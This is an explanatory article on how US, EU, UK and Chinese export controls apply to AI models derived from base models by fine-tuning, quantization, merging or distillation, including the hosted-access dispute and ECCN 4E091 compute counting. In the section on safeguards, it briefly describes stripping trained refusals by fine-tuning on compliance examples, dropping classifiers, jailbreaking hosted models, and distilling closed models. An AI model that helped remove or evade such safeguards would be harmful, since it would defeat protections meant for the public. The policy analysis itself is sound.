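# Export controls on derived and fine-tuned AI models compared with their base models

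## Derived models and what export rules can control

Export controls require a company to get its government's permission before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or foreign people. In the United States, the main rules for civilian items that also have military uses are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers. These rules are hard to apply to AI models, partly because one model can easily be turned into another. A developer can train a model further, shrink it, blend it with a second model or teach a new model to imitate it. The result is a derived model, and the original is its base model. This raises the question of whether a derived model needs an export license if its base model does.

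The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they run on the same underlying model but differ in their safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general release. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The US government restricted exports of both on June 12 and lifted the restrictions 18 days later.

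Suppose that two such products share exactly the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and differ only in their safeguards. Should an export rule treat them alike? A thief who copied the weights would get the same thing either way. A customer who types questions into a website would not. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model, and that Fable 5 offers no unique offensive capability at all. (The real pair may not be quite so clean a case. Some of Fable 5's safeguards come from training, which changes weights, so "the same underlying model" need not mean the same numbers throughout.)

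### Weights and training compute

A language model starts out as a very large set of arbitrary numbers. During training, a program repeatedly compares the model's predictions of what comes next in a text with what actually does, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. The final numbers are the model's weights. The weights and the architecture, which specifies how the numbers combine, make up the working model. Anyone who has both can run and alter the model on their own machines without the developer's consent or knowledge. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell hosted access, which lets customers use the model over the internet.

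Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For the common kind of language model in which every weight takes part in every prediction, engineers estimate it as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens comes to about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The number appeals to regulators because a developer can work it out before anyone has tested the model. It is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

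### Ways of making a derived model

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model's weights, usually on a much smaller and more specialised set of examples. By the formula, training the 70-billion-weight model above on another 100 million tokens would take about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 1/150,000 of the original run. The fine-tuned model keeps almost everything the base learned. In one popular variant, the maker freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on file, which is useless without the base but can be sent separately.

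Quantization stores each weight at lower precision. A model that fills about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight fills about 35 at 4 bits and can run on much cheaper hardware. The process needs little or no new training and, when done well, reduces accuracy only somewhat. It changes nearly every stored number, so a quantized copy's files do not match those of its base model.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models. The simplest method averages them, so each new weight is α times the weight in model A plus (1 − α) times the corresponding weight in model B. This works best when A and B were fine-tuned from the same base model. It takes almost no computation, and the merged model is derived from both A and B.

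Distillation transfers no weights. The new model's maker typically sends a base model many prompts, saves the answers and trains a different model to reproduce them. The new model can have a different architecture and size, and it learns the base model's behaviour only to the extent that the prompts elicited it. Its maker may never have dealt with the base model's developer, since the new model can be trained on answers that someone else collected.

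| Way of deriving | What passes from the base | What the maker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The weights, somewhat altered | The weights, or a hosted service that lets customers fine-tune |
| Quantization | The weights, rounded | The weights |
| Merging | A blend of several models' weights | The weights of every model in the blend |
| Distillation | Behaviour, but no weights | Hosted access, or only saved outputs |
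| Changing outside safeguards | The weights, unchanged | Control of the server, or the weights |

Derived models are common. According to an article in National Law Review, roughly 40 percent of new derivative models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face build on Qwen, the open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. K2 Think, a reasoning model from the United Arab Emirates, is also derived from Qwen. Export rules based only on who holds the weights can in principle extend to fine-tuned, quantized and merged models, but not to distilled ones.

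### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

Developers build some safeguards into a model's weights and run others outside them. They train the model to decline dangerous requests, and any copy of the weights keeps that training. Classifiers and monitoring are separate from the weights. Anthropic describes a classifier as a smaller AI system that watches the conversation and blocks the main model from answering when a request or a reply looks harmful. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the service passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, so that a user who gets slightly past them still reaches only harmless material. Monitoring looks for patterns of misuse in past use.

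The developer and, for practical purposes, anyone else with the weights can remove both the trained refusals and the classifiers. A short round of fine-tuning on examples of compliance can wear down the refusals, and the classifiers are separate programs that a new holder does not have to run. A customer with hosted access cannot switch off either safeguard but can look for a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards while they are still running. If the developer offers hosted fine-tuning, a customer's training examples may also weaken the refusals, even though the weights never leave the developer's servers and the developer's classifiers stay on.

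### The vocabulary of export control

Under BIS's *Part 772*, the EAR's glossary, an "item" is a commodity, software or technology. Software means one or more programs fixed in some tangible medium, and a program is a sequence of instructions for a computer. Technology means information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, or for a few related activities such as repair. Weights do not clearly fit either definition. They are more like numbers that a program reads than instructions, but a model cannot run without them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that giving someone access to the weights themselves is probably a release of technology. A glossary note relevant to derived models states that modifying the design of an existing item "creates a new item". BIS wrote that note about technology in general, and it is debatable whether fine-tuning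 modifies a model's "design" in this sense.

An item must first be "subject to the EAR", meaning within BIS's jurisdiction. BIS's *Part 734* covers everything in the United States and all US-origin items wherever they are. It also covers some foreign-made items, including those whose controlled US content exceeds a set share of their value (usually 10 or 25 percent, depending on the destination). An item can be subject to the EAR without requiring a license.

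The same part defines the movements that can require one:

- An export is a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States.
- A reexport sends an item that is subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another.
- An in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within one foreign country.
- A release happens when a foreign person learns technology or source code, the form of a program that people write and read, by inspecting an item or through a spoken or written exchange.
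- A deemed export is a release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. BIS counts it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

A foreign person here is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected individual such as a refugee. The term also covers foreign companies and governments. If weights are technology, letting a French engineer on a work visa inspect a weights file in California is a deemed export to France. It is not a deemed export if weights are object code, the machine-readable form of a program, because the definition excludes object code.

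Hosted access is harder to classify because the user sees only the model's answers, not its weights, architecture or source code. A Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release. According to the essay, the Commerce Department would probably answer that distillation lets users extract the technology through the model's outputs. But engineers can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from object code, and BIS still excludes object code from deemed exports. The analogy is a good one under the text of the rule but weaker as policy, since distillation at scale may be far easier than reconstructing a large program.

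The Commerce Control List is BIS's list of items that can need a license because of what they are. It has ten categories, each with five groups, and every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) whose first two characters give the category and the group. In ECCN 4E091, for example, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. That entry covered the weights of certain closed AI models. BIS created it in January 2025, never enforced it, and removed it in November 2026. Items that are subject to the EAR but have no entry of their own are labeled EAR99. A license is BIS's authorization for a particular export or other regulated activity. A license exception is a standing permission, with conditions, that makes an individual license unnecessary.

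BIS can also require a license for an item that needs none under the list. Under an end-use control, an exporter needs a license if it has "knowledge" of a forbidden use or user. Knowledge includes awareness that such a use or user is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts. BIS can also send a company an is-informed letter, which tells it that it now needs a license for named exports. BIS does not have to publish these letters. In April 2025 it used one to stop Nvidia's sales of its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge. According to National Law Review, the only public record of the letter was Nvidia's own filing with the securities regulator.

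Published technology and software are generally not subject to the EAR. BIS considers them published once someone has made them available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting them on an open website is enough. Open-weight models therefore largely fall outside US export rules. If a company fine-tunes such a model and keeps the result to itself, the exclusion does not cover the fine-tuned model, because it has not been published. Some published encryption software remains subject to the EAR, as do files that a computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make the frame of a gun.

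### Three things a rule can attach to

Some rules depend on an item's technical parameters. BIS gives the example of a hypothetical product that is on the control list only if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. A rule for models could use training compute, or a score on a test of dangerous skills, instead of clock speed. Its drafters would have to decide whether to measure the derived model by itself or together with its base. Destination usually matters as well. In November 2026 BIS issued an interim final rule (one that takes effect before the agency has considered public comments) requiring a license for certain advanced chips bound for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the requirement depends on the chip and the destination, regardless of how the buyer intends to use the chip,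 though BIS exempts recipients with US headquarters if the supplier files monthly reports.

Other rules depend on who receives the model or how it will be used. An exporter may then need no license to send a file to a hospital but need one to send the same file to a military intelligence service. These rules apply regardless of how a model was made, so no one has to decide whether a fine-tuned model is a new item. However, their effectiveness depends on how well exporters know their customers, and a developer with millions of anonymous users knows very little about most of them.

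A rule can also control the act of giving access, as the November 2026 rule does for chips but not for models. Its new section 744.24 requires a license when a party knows that covered chips are going to a data center that will give companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", BIS's measure of combined computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) calls the section an end-use control, which is its legal form, while Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) refers to "access-based controls", which describes the trigger. Chips that have not moved for years can need a license once the operator starts renting them to a different customer. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the EAR, and WilmerHale doubts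 whether the agency has authority for every part of the new rule, given that a bill to grant it such power over remote access has not become law.

A threshold on training compute would catch both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 or neither, because safeguards barely change the total. A rule about recipients might well restrict Mythos 5 less, even though it has fewer safeguards, because Anthropic chose its few users and knew who they were, while Fable 5 was open to the public. A rule about access could depend on what a customer can get out of the service. Fable 5's classifiers would then count in its favour for as long as the weights stayed on servers that Anthropic or its hosting partners control.

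## Deciding whether a derived model needs an export license today

As of December 2026, no entry on the Commerce Control List specifically covers AI model weights, so a derived model rarely needs a US export license because of what it is. It can still need one because of where it is going, who will receive it or what they will do with it, or because BIS has told its owner by letter that a license is required. Exporters first determine whether the EAR applies to the model at all, then consider these other grounds in order. At some steps, but not all, the answer for a base model also applies to its derivatives.

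### Whether the EAR applies to the model

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (2026), part 734 of the EAR, covers anything located in the United States. If a company privately fine-tunes Qwen on a server in California, the resulting model is therefore subject to the EAR, even though Alibaba made the base model in China. Closed weights that leave the United States stay subject to the EAR no matter who receives them. A quantized copy made in Toronto from US weights is probably still a US-origin item, since quantizing adds nothing new. Heavier changes are harder to classify because part 734 has no test for how much foreign work turns a US model into a foreign model with US content.

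If the derived model counts as foreign, its maker has to work out how much controlled US content it holds, meaning content that would itself need a license for the destination. The limit, called the de minimis level, is 25 percent of the item's value for most countries and 10 percent for a few embargoed ones. For example, if a Canadian company pays $2 million for the weights of a closed US model, fine-tunes them and sells the result for $10 million, the US share is 20 percent, which is under the limit for Brazil and over it for Cuba. If the US weights need no license for Brazil, the controlled share for Brazil is zero. The company has to do this calculation itself and keep a record of its method. If it classes the weights as technology, it must also file a one-time report with BIS before it relies on the de minimis exclusion.

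How to value a base model's contribution is an open question. The base accounts for nearly all the training compute behind a typical fine-tuned model, but the rule is based on value. The rule's wording is also broader for technology than for software. It covers foreign technology "commingled with or drawn from" controlled US technology, and a distilled model is arguably drawn from its base even though it doesn't copy the base's weights. This matters little at present because the base is rarely controlled.

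A foreign-made item can also be subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which created ECCN 4E091, included a provision of this kind, section 734.9(l), for weights. As National Law Review explains, it covered weights trained anywhere in the world at a facility built around US-origin AI chips. BIS removed that provision and 4E091 in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's guide to the new rule, *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The direct-product rule for advanced computing items in section 734.9(h) survives, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes, but it covers hardware and related items, not models trained on that hardware. Training a model on Nvidia chips at a lab in Abu Dhabi therefore does not by itself make the model subject to the EAR.

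### Whether anyone has published it

The exclusion for published software and technology applies to each model separately. A private fine-tune of an open-weight model does not qualify for it (see the previous section). If a developer keeps a large model closed but publishes a small model distilled from it, the small model is not subject to the EAR, though the large one still is. Published weights also don't count in the de minimis calculation, so a foreign company that builds on an open-weight US model has no controlled US content to include.

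A French fine-tune of published US weights, made and kept in France, inherits no EAR exposure from its base model at this step. National Law Review's July 2026 claim that any national model built on a US or Chinese base "inherits the underlying ecosystem's legal exposure" is therefore too broad as a statement about the EAR. The claim holds better for products that depend on hosted access to a closed model, because the developer or the US government can cut off that access.

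The license on open weights can also affect whether they count as published, because the public must be free to redistribute a published item. The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model under the MIT license, which lets anyone redistribute the files. A license that forbids redistribution, or allows it only to approved people, makes it less clear that the weights meet this requirement.

A hosted model is hard to describe as published just because anyone can sign up for it. Anthropic gave the public access to Fable 5's answers but not to the model itself. A developer that says its users never receive the model can hardly also say that it has made the model available to them, except as a fallback argument in court. Harvard Law Review, however, calls the exclusion for published items a "plausible out" for Anthropic.

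### Whether the control list describes it

An unpublished model that is subject to the EAR needs a classification. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) classified certain closed weights under ECCN 4E091. Now that 4E091 is gone, a general-purpose model is EAR99 by default. Exporters can send EAR99 items to most countries without a license, and the main exception is embargoed destinations.

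A specialised model might still meet the description of an older entry. ECCN 4D004 covers software specially designed or modified to generate, control or deliver "intrusion software", which is roughly code that evades a computer's defences to take data or change how programs run. ECCN 4E001 includes some of the technology for developing such code, with exceptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. A general-purpose model that can write good exploits is probably not "specially designed" for that purpose, but a version fine-tuned to do little else might be, and it would then have an ECCN that its base lacks. Conversely, if an entry depends on a technical parameter that a derived model no longer meets, the entry does not cover that model, even if it covers the base.

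BIS can fill the gap left by 4E091 fairly quickly. It keeps a holding category, the ECCN 0Y521 series, for items whose permanent classification it has not yet decided. In January 2020 it used the series for software that trains neural networks to analyse geospatial images. The law firm Mayer Brown suggests in an article on Mondaq (2026) that BIS could use the category to publish the technical parameters of the AI models that concern it. The drafters would then have to specify whether the entry covers fine-tuned and quantized versions, which is unclear for weights under every current entry.

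A company that is unsure can ask BIS to classify its model. But under part 734, neither a classification nor an advisory opinion counts as a determination that an item is subject to the EAR. A company whose model is classified as EAR99 could still dispute whether BIS has jurisdiction over it.

### Users, uses and letters

Part 744 of the EAR contains most of the rules on end uses and end users, which also apply to EAR99 items. Most of these rules apply regardless of whether a model was derived from another. For example, an exporter who knows that a model is going to a Chinese military-intelligence service needs a license whether it is a base model or a derivative.

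BIS explained in an advisory opinion (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009) that section 744.6 of the EAR restricts US persons from providing services that they know will directly assist certain missile, chemical-weapon or biological-weapon activities, whether or not the service involves an item subject to the EAR. An American engineer who helps a foreign weapons laboratory fine-tune a published Chinese model could therefore need a license for the work, even though the weights don't.

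The new data-center rule, section 744.24, affects derived models through the chips used to make them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) estimates the rule's threshold at about 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A typical fine-tuning job needs far fewer, but BIS adds up all the access that companies from China and the other covered countries receive at one site or across linked sites, so a small job can count towards a large total. According to Holland & Knight, BIS also counts access by a customer from elsewhere who trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A Singaporean start-up that rents chips in Malaysia to fine-tune a model for a client in Shanghai could therefore help trigger a license requirement for the chips. If it rented chips in Texas instead, the rule would not apply by its terms, because those chips have never left the United States.

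Conditions on a chip license can also restrict transfers of model weights trained on those chips. BIS has reviewed exports of H200-class chips to China case by case since January 2026. National Law Review reports that one of BIS's nine conditions requires cloud companies receiving the chips to commit not to transfer model weights trained on them. That description does not distinguish between models trained from scratch and models fine-tuned on the chips.

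The remaining possibility is an is-informed letter from BIS. Whether a letter about a base model also covers its derivatives depends on the wording. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two products by name, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and later lifted the restrictions on both. Had the restrictions stayed in place, it would have been unclear whether a quantized or fine-tuned version under another name also needed a license. Because these letters can stay secret, a partner or customer who holds a derived model may not know that the base model is restricted, and can't rule out a letter by reading the regulations.

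### Is hosted access an export?

These steps lead to a license requirement only if somebody exports, reexports or transfers something, or performs an activity that part 744 restricts even without an export. Sending a weights file abroad is plainly an export, but it is much less clear whether letting a person abroad type questions into a model in Virginia is one. The Commerce Department's June 2026 action departed furthest from its earlier advice on this kind of remote access.

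BIS gave that advice in three opinions. In the first, from 2009, it told a company that renting out computing power over the internet was not subject to the EAR, because the provider was not shipping or transmitting "any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS added that the provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality, and that if a user exported data produced with the rented computers, the provider would not ordinarily be the exporter. On that reasoning, a cloud company does not export a model merely because a foreign customer fine-tunes one on its machines and downloads the result.

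BIS lists the second advisory opinion as "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports", dated January 2011. The software industry group BSA quotes it as repeating the 2009 conclusion. BIS also said that a cloud provider does not make a deemed export when its foreign administrators see technology that customers store on its system.

Of the three, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) covers the case closest to a chatbot. A company asked about applications that customers use entirely over the internet, without downloading them. BIS answered that no software was exported, since the foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back. It reached this conclusion even for encryption software on the control list, and even where the users were foreign governments. If a model is software, the opinion covers hosted access almost exactly. But BIS also wrote that "there may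 be export of technology in this context", so the answer could be different if weights or outputs are technology, as they must be under Commerce's theory.

The definition of a release is narrow. According to the Harvard Law Review, BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is "theoretical or potential access" to technology. The user has to learn the technology itself, which a hosted model's answers do not reveal. The exclusion of object code from deemed exports supports the same conclusion.

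In June 2026 Commerce nevertheless required a license both for sending the models out of the United States and for releasing them to foreign nationals anywhere, and it applied this to hosted access. Mayer Brown, in the Mondaq article, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Under section 744.22(b) of the EAR, BIS can require a license when it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in certain countries. Both provisions authorise controls on exports, reexports and transfers, but neither settles whether a chat session is any of these.

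Calling the whole model "technology" is also problematic because the EAR defines technology in relation to an item it serves, and Commerce did not identify that item in the letter. The definition does mention "models", but according to Mayer Brown the word has been there since at least 1996, long before anyone could have meant a language model by it.

#### Distillation and the outputs theory

Commerce's best argument is probably that a foreign lab with hosted access can use distillation to gain, over time, much of what it would get from a transfer of weights. Anthropic has itself warned that foreign labs such as DeepSeek have extracted capabilities from its models in this way. The argument fits a customer who sends millions of carefully chosen prompts far better than a lawyer in Toronto who asks for help with a brief. If access counted as a release only once someone could use it to distil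 the model, BIS would need a threshold for the number or kind of queries, but the EAR has none, and the letter covered every foreign user from the first query.

Law professor Alan Rozenshtein proposed a different theory in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, a June 2026 Lawfare article. As Harvard Law Review summarises it, each output might be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop an item that the EAR already regulates. This avoids the argument about release, since the user undoubtedly receives the answer. It also makes the model's origin irrelevant, because a detailed answer on making a listed missile part would be technology whether it came from the base model, a fine-tune or a distilled copy.

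Harvard Law Review objects that Commerce did not rely on this theory. The letter restricted the models themselves and identified no controlled items that their answers would help anyone make. Answers that do not exist yet also cannot have been released to anybody. In any case, the theory would support a much narrower control. Most answers do not concern listed items, and an answer that only repeats published information would normally fall outside the EAR. That leaves unpublished information about listed items, which the model either learned from private data or inferred. Such information could still matter for a model that finds new software vulnerabilities, but it does not justify requiring a license for every conversation.

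As the regulations are written, the case against treating ordinary hosted access as an export is stronger. The remaining uncertainty comes mostly from the unsettled status of weights and BIS's 2014 reservation about technology. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". This helps explain why a government might want to control such access and why rules about moving items fit it badly.

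#### The bill and the lawsuit

Congress could settle the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the 2018 statute to let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now, and WilmerHale notes that BIS had pressed for it, apparently on the same premise. The inference has some force, but agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they believe they already have. The bill had not become law when WilmerHale wrote on November 18, 2026. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

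BIS meanwhile restricted remote access to chips without waiting for Congress. Its November rule does not settle how remote access to models is treated, because the license requirement in section 744.24 still applies to hardware, and BIS describes a change in how a data center uses its chips as an in-country transfer. A hosted model may involve no corresponding change, because the weights can stay on the same American server while different people send the model questions.

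The courts had a chance to rule in *Legion LegalTech v. United States*. Legion, a San Jose company that makes software for litigators, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23, 2026. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that its developers included Canadians working from Canada, and that Legion claimed losing Fable 5 did it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm. Legion asked the court to set the directive aside and planned to seek a preliminary order against it, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Anthropic was not a party. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority and that a model and its outputs are informational materials, a category that Congress has protected from some sanctions.

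No judge decided any of this, because Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims by July 7, days after news that the government had rescinded the directive, as Sawicki (2026) reports in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. Another company could bring the same arguments if BIS sent a similar letter. Like Legion, it would generally have to show that BIS went beyond the 2018 statute or violated the Constitution, because the statute exempts BIS's export-control decisions from the usual judicial review of federal agencies. It would also have to keep the case alive if the government lifted the restriction before a ruling.

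### Five cases

The first case is a closed model that a US developer hosts in the United States behind classifiers and offers to customers in most of the world. The model is unpublished and subject to the EAR, and it is classified as EAR99 if it is general-purpose. Under the advisory opinions, answering foreign customers' questions does not export software. The developer needs no license from BIS unless an answer amounts to controlled technology, a part 744 rule applies or BIS tells the developer by letter that it needs one. Treasury Department sanctions may separately prohibit providing the service to some countries, as BIS pointed out in 2009. No step depends on whether the model has classifiers, so they do not change its classification, but they can help the developer show that it does not knowingly assist a forbidden use.

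If the developer sends the same weights to a partner in London and lets the partner run them with fewer safeguards, that is an export on any reading of the rules. It still needs no license if the weights are EAR99 and the partner plans no prohibited use. The partner can remove any safeguards, but it must follow the EAR if it sends the weights on, because they remain a US-origin item. By contrast, in June 2026 Commerce required a license before a British customer could ask Fable 5 a question. Under the published rules, sending a model's entire weights requires no more permission than answering a question with it, and Commerce had to use a letter to impose the license requirement.

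A closed fine-tune of open weights needs a license under the published rules in the same few situations, but it is somewhat unclear which part of it the EAR covers. If a company in Boston trains a small add-on file for a published model and keeps that file private, the add-on is subject to the EAR and the base model is not. If the company instead merges the changes into a complete set of new weights, the whole file is unpublished, although anyone with the published base could subtract it and recover the changes. It would be strange for the legal answer to depend on the file format, but it is safer to treat the complete file as one unpublished item. If a company in Paris does the same work with its own data, the resulting model is outside the EAR, at least while it stays out of the United States.

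#### A model trained on controlled technical data

Of the five, a model fine-tuned on export-controlled technical data is the most likely to need a license. For example, an aerospace company might train a closed model on its own manuals for the hot parts of jet engines so that its engineers can ask it questions. The company first has to determine which agency controls the data. Part 734 excludes items that other agencies control exclusively, including those on the State Department's munitions list and certain nuclear technology that the Department of Energy regulates. If the manuals are on the munitions list, the company has to follow the State Department's rules, under which a defense article remains controlled after it becomes part of another product.

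If the manuals fall under the EAR, giving them to a foreign contractor for labeling or uploading them to a fine-tuning service whose servers are abroad counts as an export, even if training hasn't begun. BIS does not count the transfer of unclassified data as an export if the sender keeps it encrypted from end to end and meets certain other conditions, but that is little help here because the service has to decrypt the data to train on it.

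BIS has not published a test for whether the trained weights are themselves controlled, so the answer depends on interpretation. Language models can sometimes reproduce training text word for word, and a model that describes a controlled manufacturing process when asked effectively contains that information. Another model trained on the same manuals might have learned only their vocabulary and style. The control list covers technology "required" for a listed item, which the EAR limits to the part peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance. A reasonable test would therefore be whether users can extract that technology from the model. Because it is hard to prove that they cannot, a careful company would handle the weights as it handles the manuals.

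The dispute over hosted access is largely irrelevant in this case. When a German engineer on a work visa prompts the model for how to cast a turbine blade and the output describes the controlled process, the company has released technology to a foreign person, just as if a colleague had explained it. Rozenshtein's theory works best in this situation, and BIS's 2014 reservation about technology plainly applies. The base model's EAR99 status is no defence, because the controlled information came from the fine-tuning data.

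Moving the work abroad does not necessarily avoid the EAR either. Part 734 allows no de minimis level for US technology on certain jet-engine components when someone abroad has "redrawn, used, consulted, or otherwise commingled" it. If a foreign subsidiary fine-tunes its own model on manuals containing this technology, the resulting technology could be subject to the EAR even if the US material is a tiny share of the training set.

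#### A small model distilled from a closed one

A US developer that distils its own closed model in the United States has made a new US-origin item, probably EAR99, and can send it to most countries without a license. The case is harder when a foreign lab collects a closed US model's answers over the internet and trains a small student model on them abroad. The student contains no US weights. Its base has no ECCN, so the student is not the direct product of any specified US technology, and the "drawn from" wording in the de minimis rule does not apply because there is no controlled technology for the student to be drawn from. The student is therefore outside the EAR, unless the answers included controlled technology.

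Even if Commerce is right that hosted access is an export, this gives it little control over a finished student model, because the export happens while the lab is querying the original model. The original model's developer might have needed a license to answer those queries, but the student would still be a foreign item. The published rule most likely to restrict the lab is section 744.24. A Chinese lab that rents enough advanced chips in Malaysia can trigger a license requirement for those chips, regardless of what it trains or whose model it distils.

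### The European, British and Chinese lists

Other countries reach mostly similar results by somewhat different routes. The main EU law is Regulation 2021/821, and through 2025 its list of controlled items, Annex I, had no entry for AI model weights. Like the US list, Annex I does cover certain software for producing intrusion software, because both lists follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among some forty countries on what to control. A model fine-tuned to write exploits therefore raises the same question under EU and US rules, which is whether it was specially designed to produce intrusion software.

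The EU defines an export to include making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU. This could cover placing weights on a server from which a foreign partner can download them. The definition applies less naturally to a chat service, where the model itself never becomes available, though it does not distinguish source code from object code. The EU also has no general rule on deemed exports, so a company in Munich does not export a model merely by showing it to an American employee there.

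In the first three cases, an EU exporter would ordinarily need no license unless a catch-all rule applied. Under Article 4 of the regulation, unlisted items need a license if the exporter knows that they are for weapons of mass destruction or for certain military uses in countries under an arms embargo, or if a national authority tells the exporter so. Such a notice from the authority is the nearest European equivalent of an is-informed letter, but Article 4 limits it to those uses. Technology required for a listed item stays controlled even when someone applies it to an unlisted one, so a model that could reproduce controlled engine data would be as risky to export from the EU as from the United States. A student model that a foreign lab distils abroad would fall outside EU control, because the EU has no counterpart to the American direct-product and de minimis rules.

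After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom kept the EU's earlier definitions and most of its list, which it applies through the Export Control Order 2008. British results for the five cases should be much the same. One difference is that the order can require a license to transfer software or technology within the United Kingdom if the person transferring it knows that it is destined for use abroad in weapons of mass destruction.

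Two Chinese control lists could apply to a derived model. The dual-use list, which the government consolidated in December 2024, falls under the Export Control Law of 2020. That law covers the supply of controlled items to foreign organisations and individuals as well as shipments out of China, so it is closer to the American rules on deemed exports than to the European definition of an export. A separate catalogue restricts exports of Chinese technology. Since 2020 it has included "artificial intelligence interactive interface technology", and its examples include speech recognition and the understanding of interactions. Read broadly, this entry could cover a chatbot and any fine-tune of one. However, Chinese companies publish the weights of their leading models, which suggests that the authorities do not apply the entry to ordinary releases.

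China may have more legal power than the EU or the United Kingdom to control derived models made abroad. Regulations that took effect in December 2024 allow its commerce ministry to extend controls to foreign products that contain Chinese dual-use items or are made with Chinese technology. The ministry did this for rare earths in October 2025 and suspended the measure a month later. If it added a Chinese model's weights to its control list, it could try to control foreign fine-tunes in the same way.

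## Counting training compute across a base model and its modifications

The only U.S. export rule that dealt expressly with derived models was ECCN 4E091, the entry for closed model weights that the Bureau of Industry and Security created as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. It no longer applies, but its drafters had to specify how a rule based on training compute should treat fine-tuning, distillation and quantization, and anyone who writes another such rule will face the same choices.

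### How ECCN 4E091 counted

The entry covered the weights of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, unless an exclusion applied. BIS explained that controlling weaker models would achieve little because they were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier. BIS called compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and promised to consider better measures if they emerged.

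Covered weights needed a license for every destination, and BIS would normally refuse one except for 18 partner countries and territories, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan. A license exception let most companies with headquarters in those places or the United States receive weights without an individual license if they kept the weights secure. The rule placed no new restrictions on hosted access. BIS presented this as an advantage because customers abroad could keep using the most advanced models while the weights stayed in safe places.

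A technical note to the entry adopted the usual 6 × N × D estimate and explained the 6. Running one training example forward through a simple layer takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2N operations, and working backward to calculate how each weight should change takes another 4N. Collecting and preparing the data does not count toward the total.

The same note counted "any subsequent training, such as fine-tuning" together with the original run. A closed base model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations would have been just below the threshold, but fine-tuning it with another 2 × 10²⁴ would have brought the new version's total to 1.01 × 10²⁶, above the threshold. A quantized copy kept the full count of the model it came from, because rounding the weights does not undo any training. The entry did not mention merging, so it is unclear whether a model made by averaging two unrelated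 closed models, each trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, would have had a count of 6 × 10²⁵ or 1.2 × 10²⁶.

#### Distilled models

Another technical note covered models trained on other models' outputs. If more than ten percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the maker had to add the operations spent generating that data. If the generating model's weights were also unpublished, the maker had to add all the operations used to train that model.

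Suppose a lab trains a student model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, and 40 percent of them use answers from a closed model, its teacher, which took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Generating the answers took 10²³. The student's total is

5 × 10²⁴ + 10²³ + 2 × 10²⁶ ≈ 2.05 × 10²⁶

and the student is over the threshold, although the lab's own share of the work is about 2.5 percent. If the teacher had been an open-weight model, the total would have been only 5.1 × 10²⁴.

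BIS treated different checkpoints (versions saved during training) and fine-tuned variants of one teacher as a single model, so a lab could not avoid the ten percent test by dividing its questions among them. If several closed teachers each passed the test, only the largest of their training counts was added. No operation counted twice, even if two teachers had learned from the same earlier model.

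#### Published weights and weaker closed models

The entry did not cover published weights, however much compute was used to train them. BIS said that no known open-weight model had yet reached 10²⁶ operations and that, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of open models outweighed their risks.

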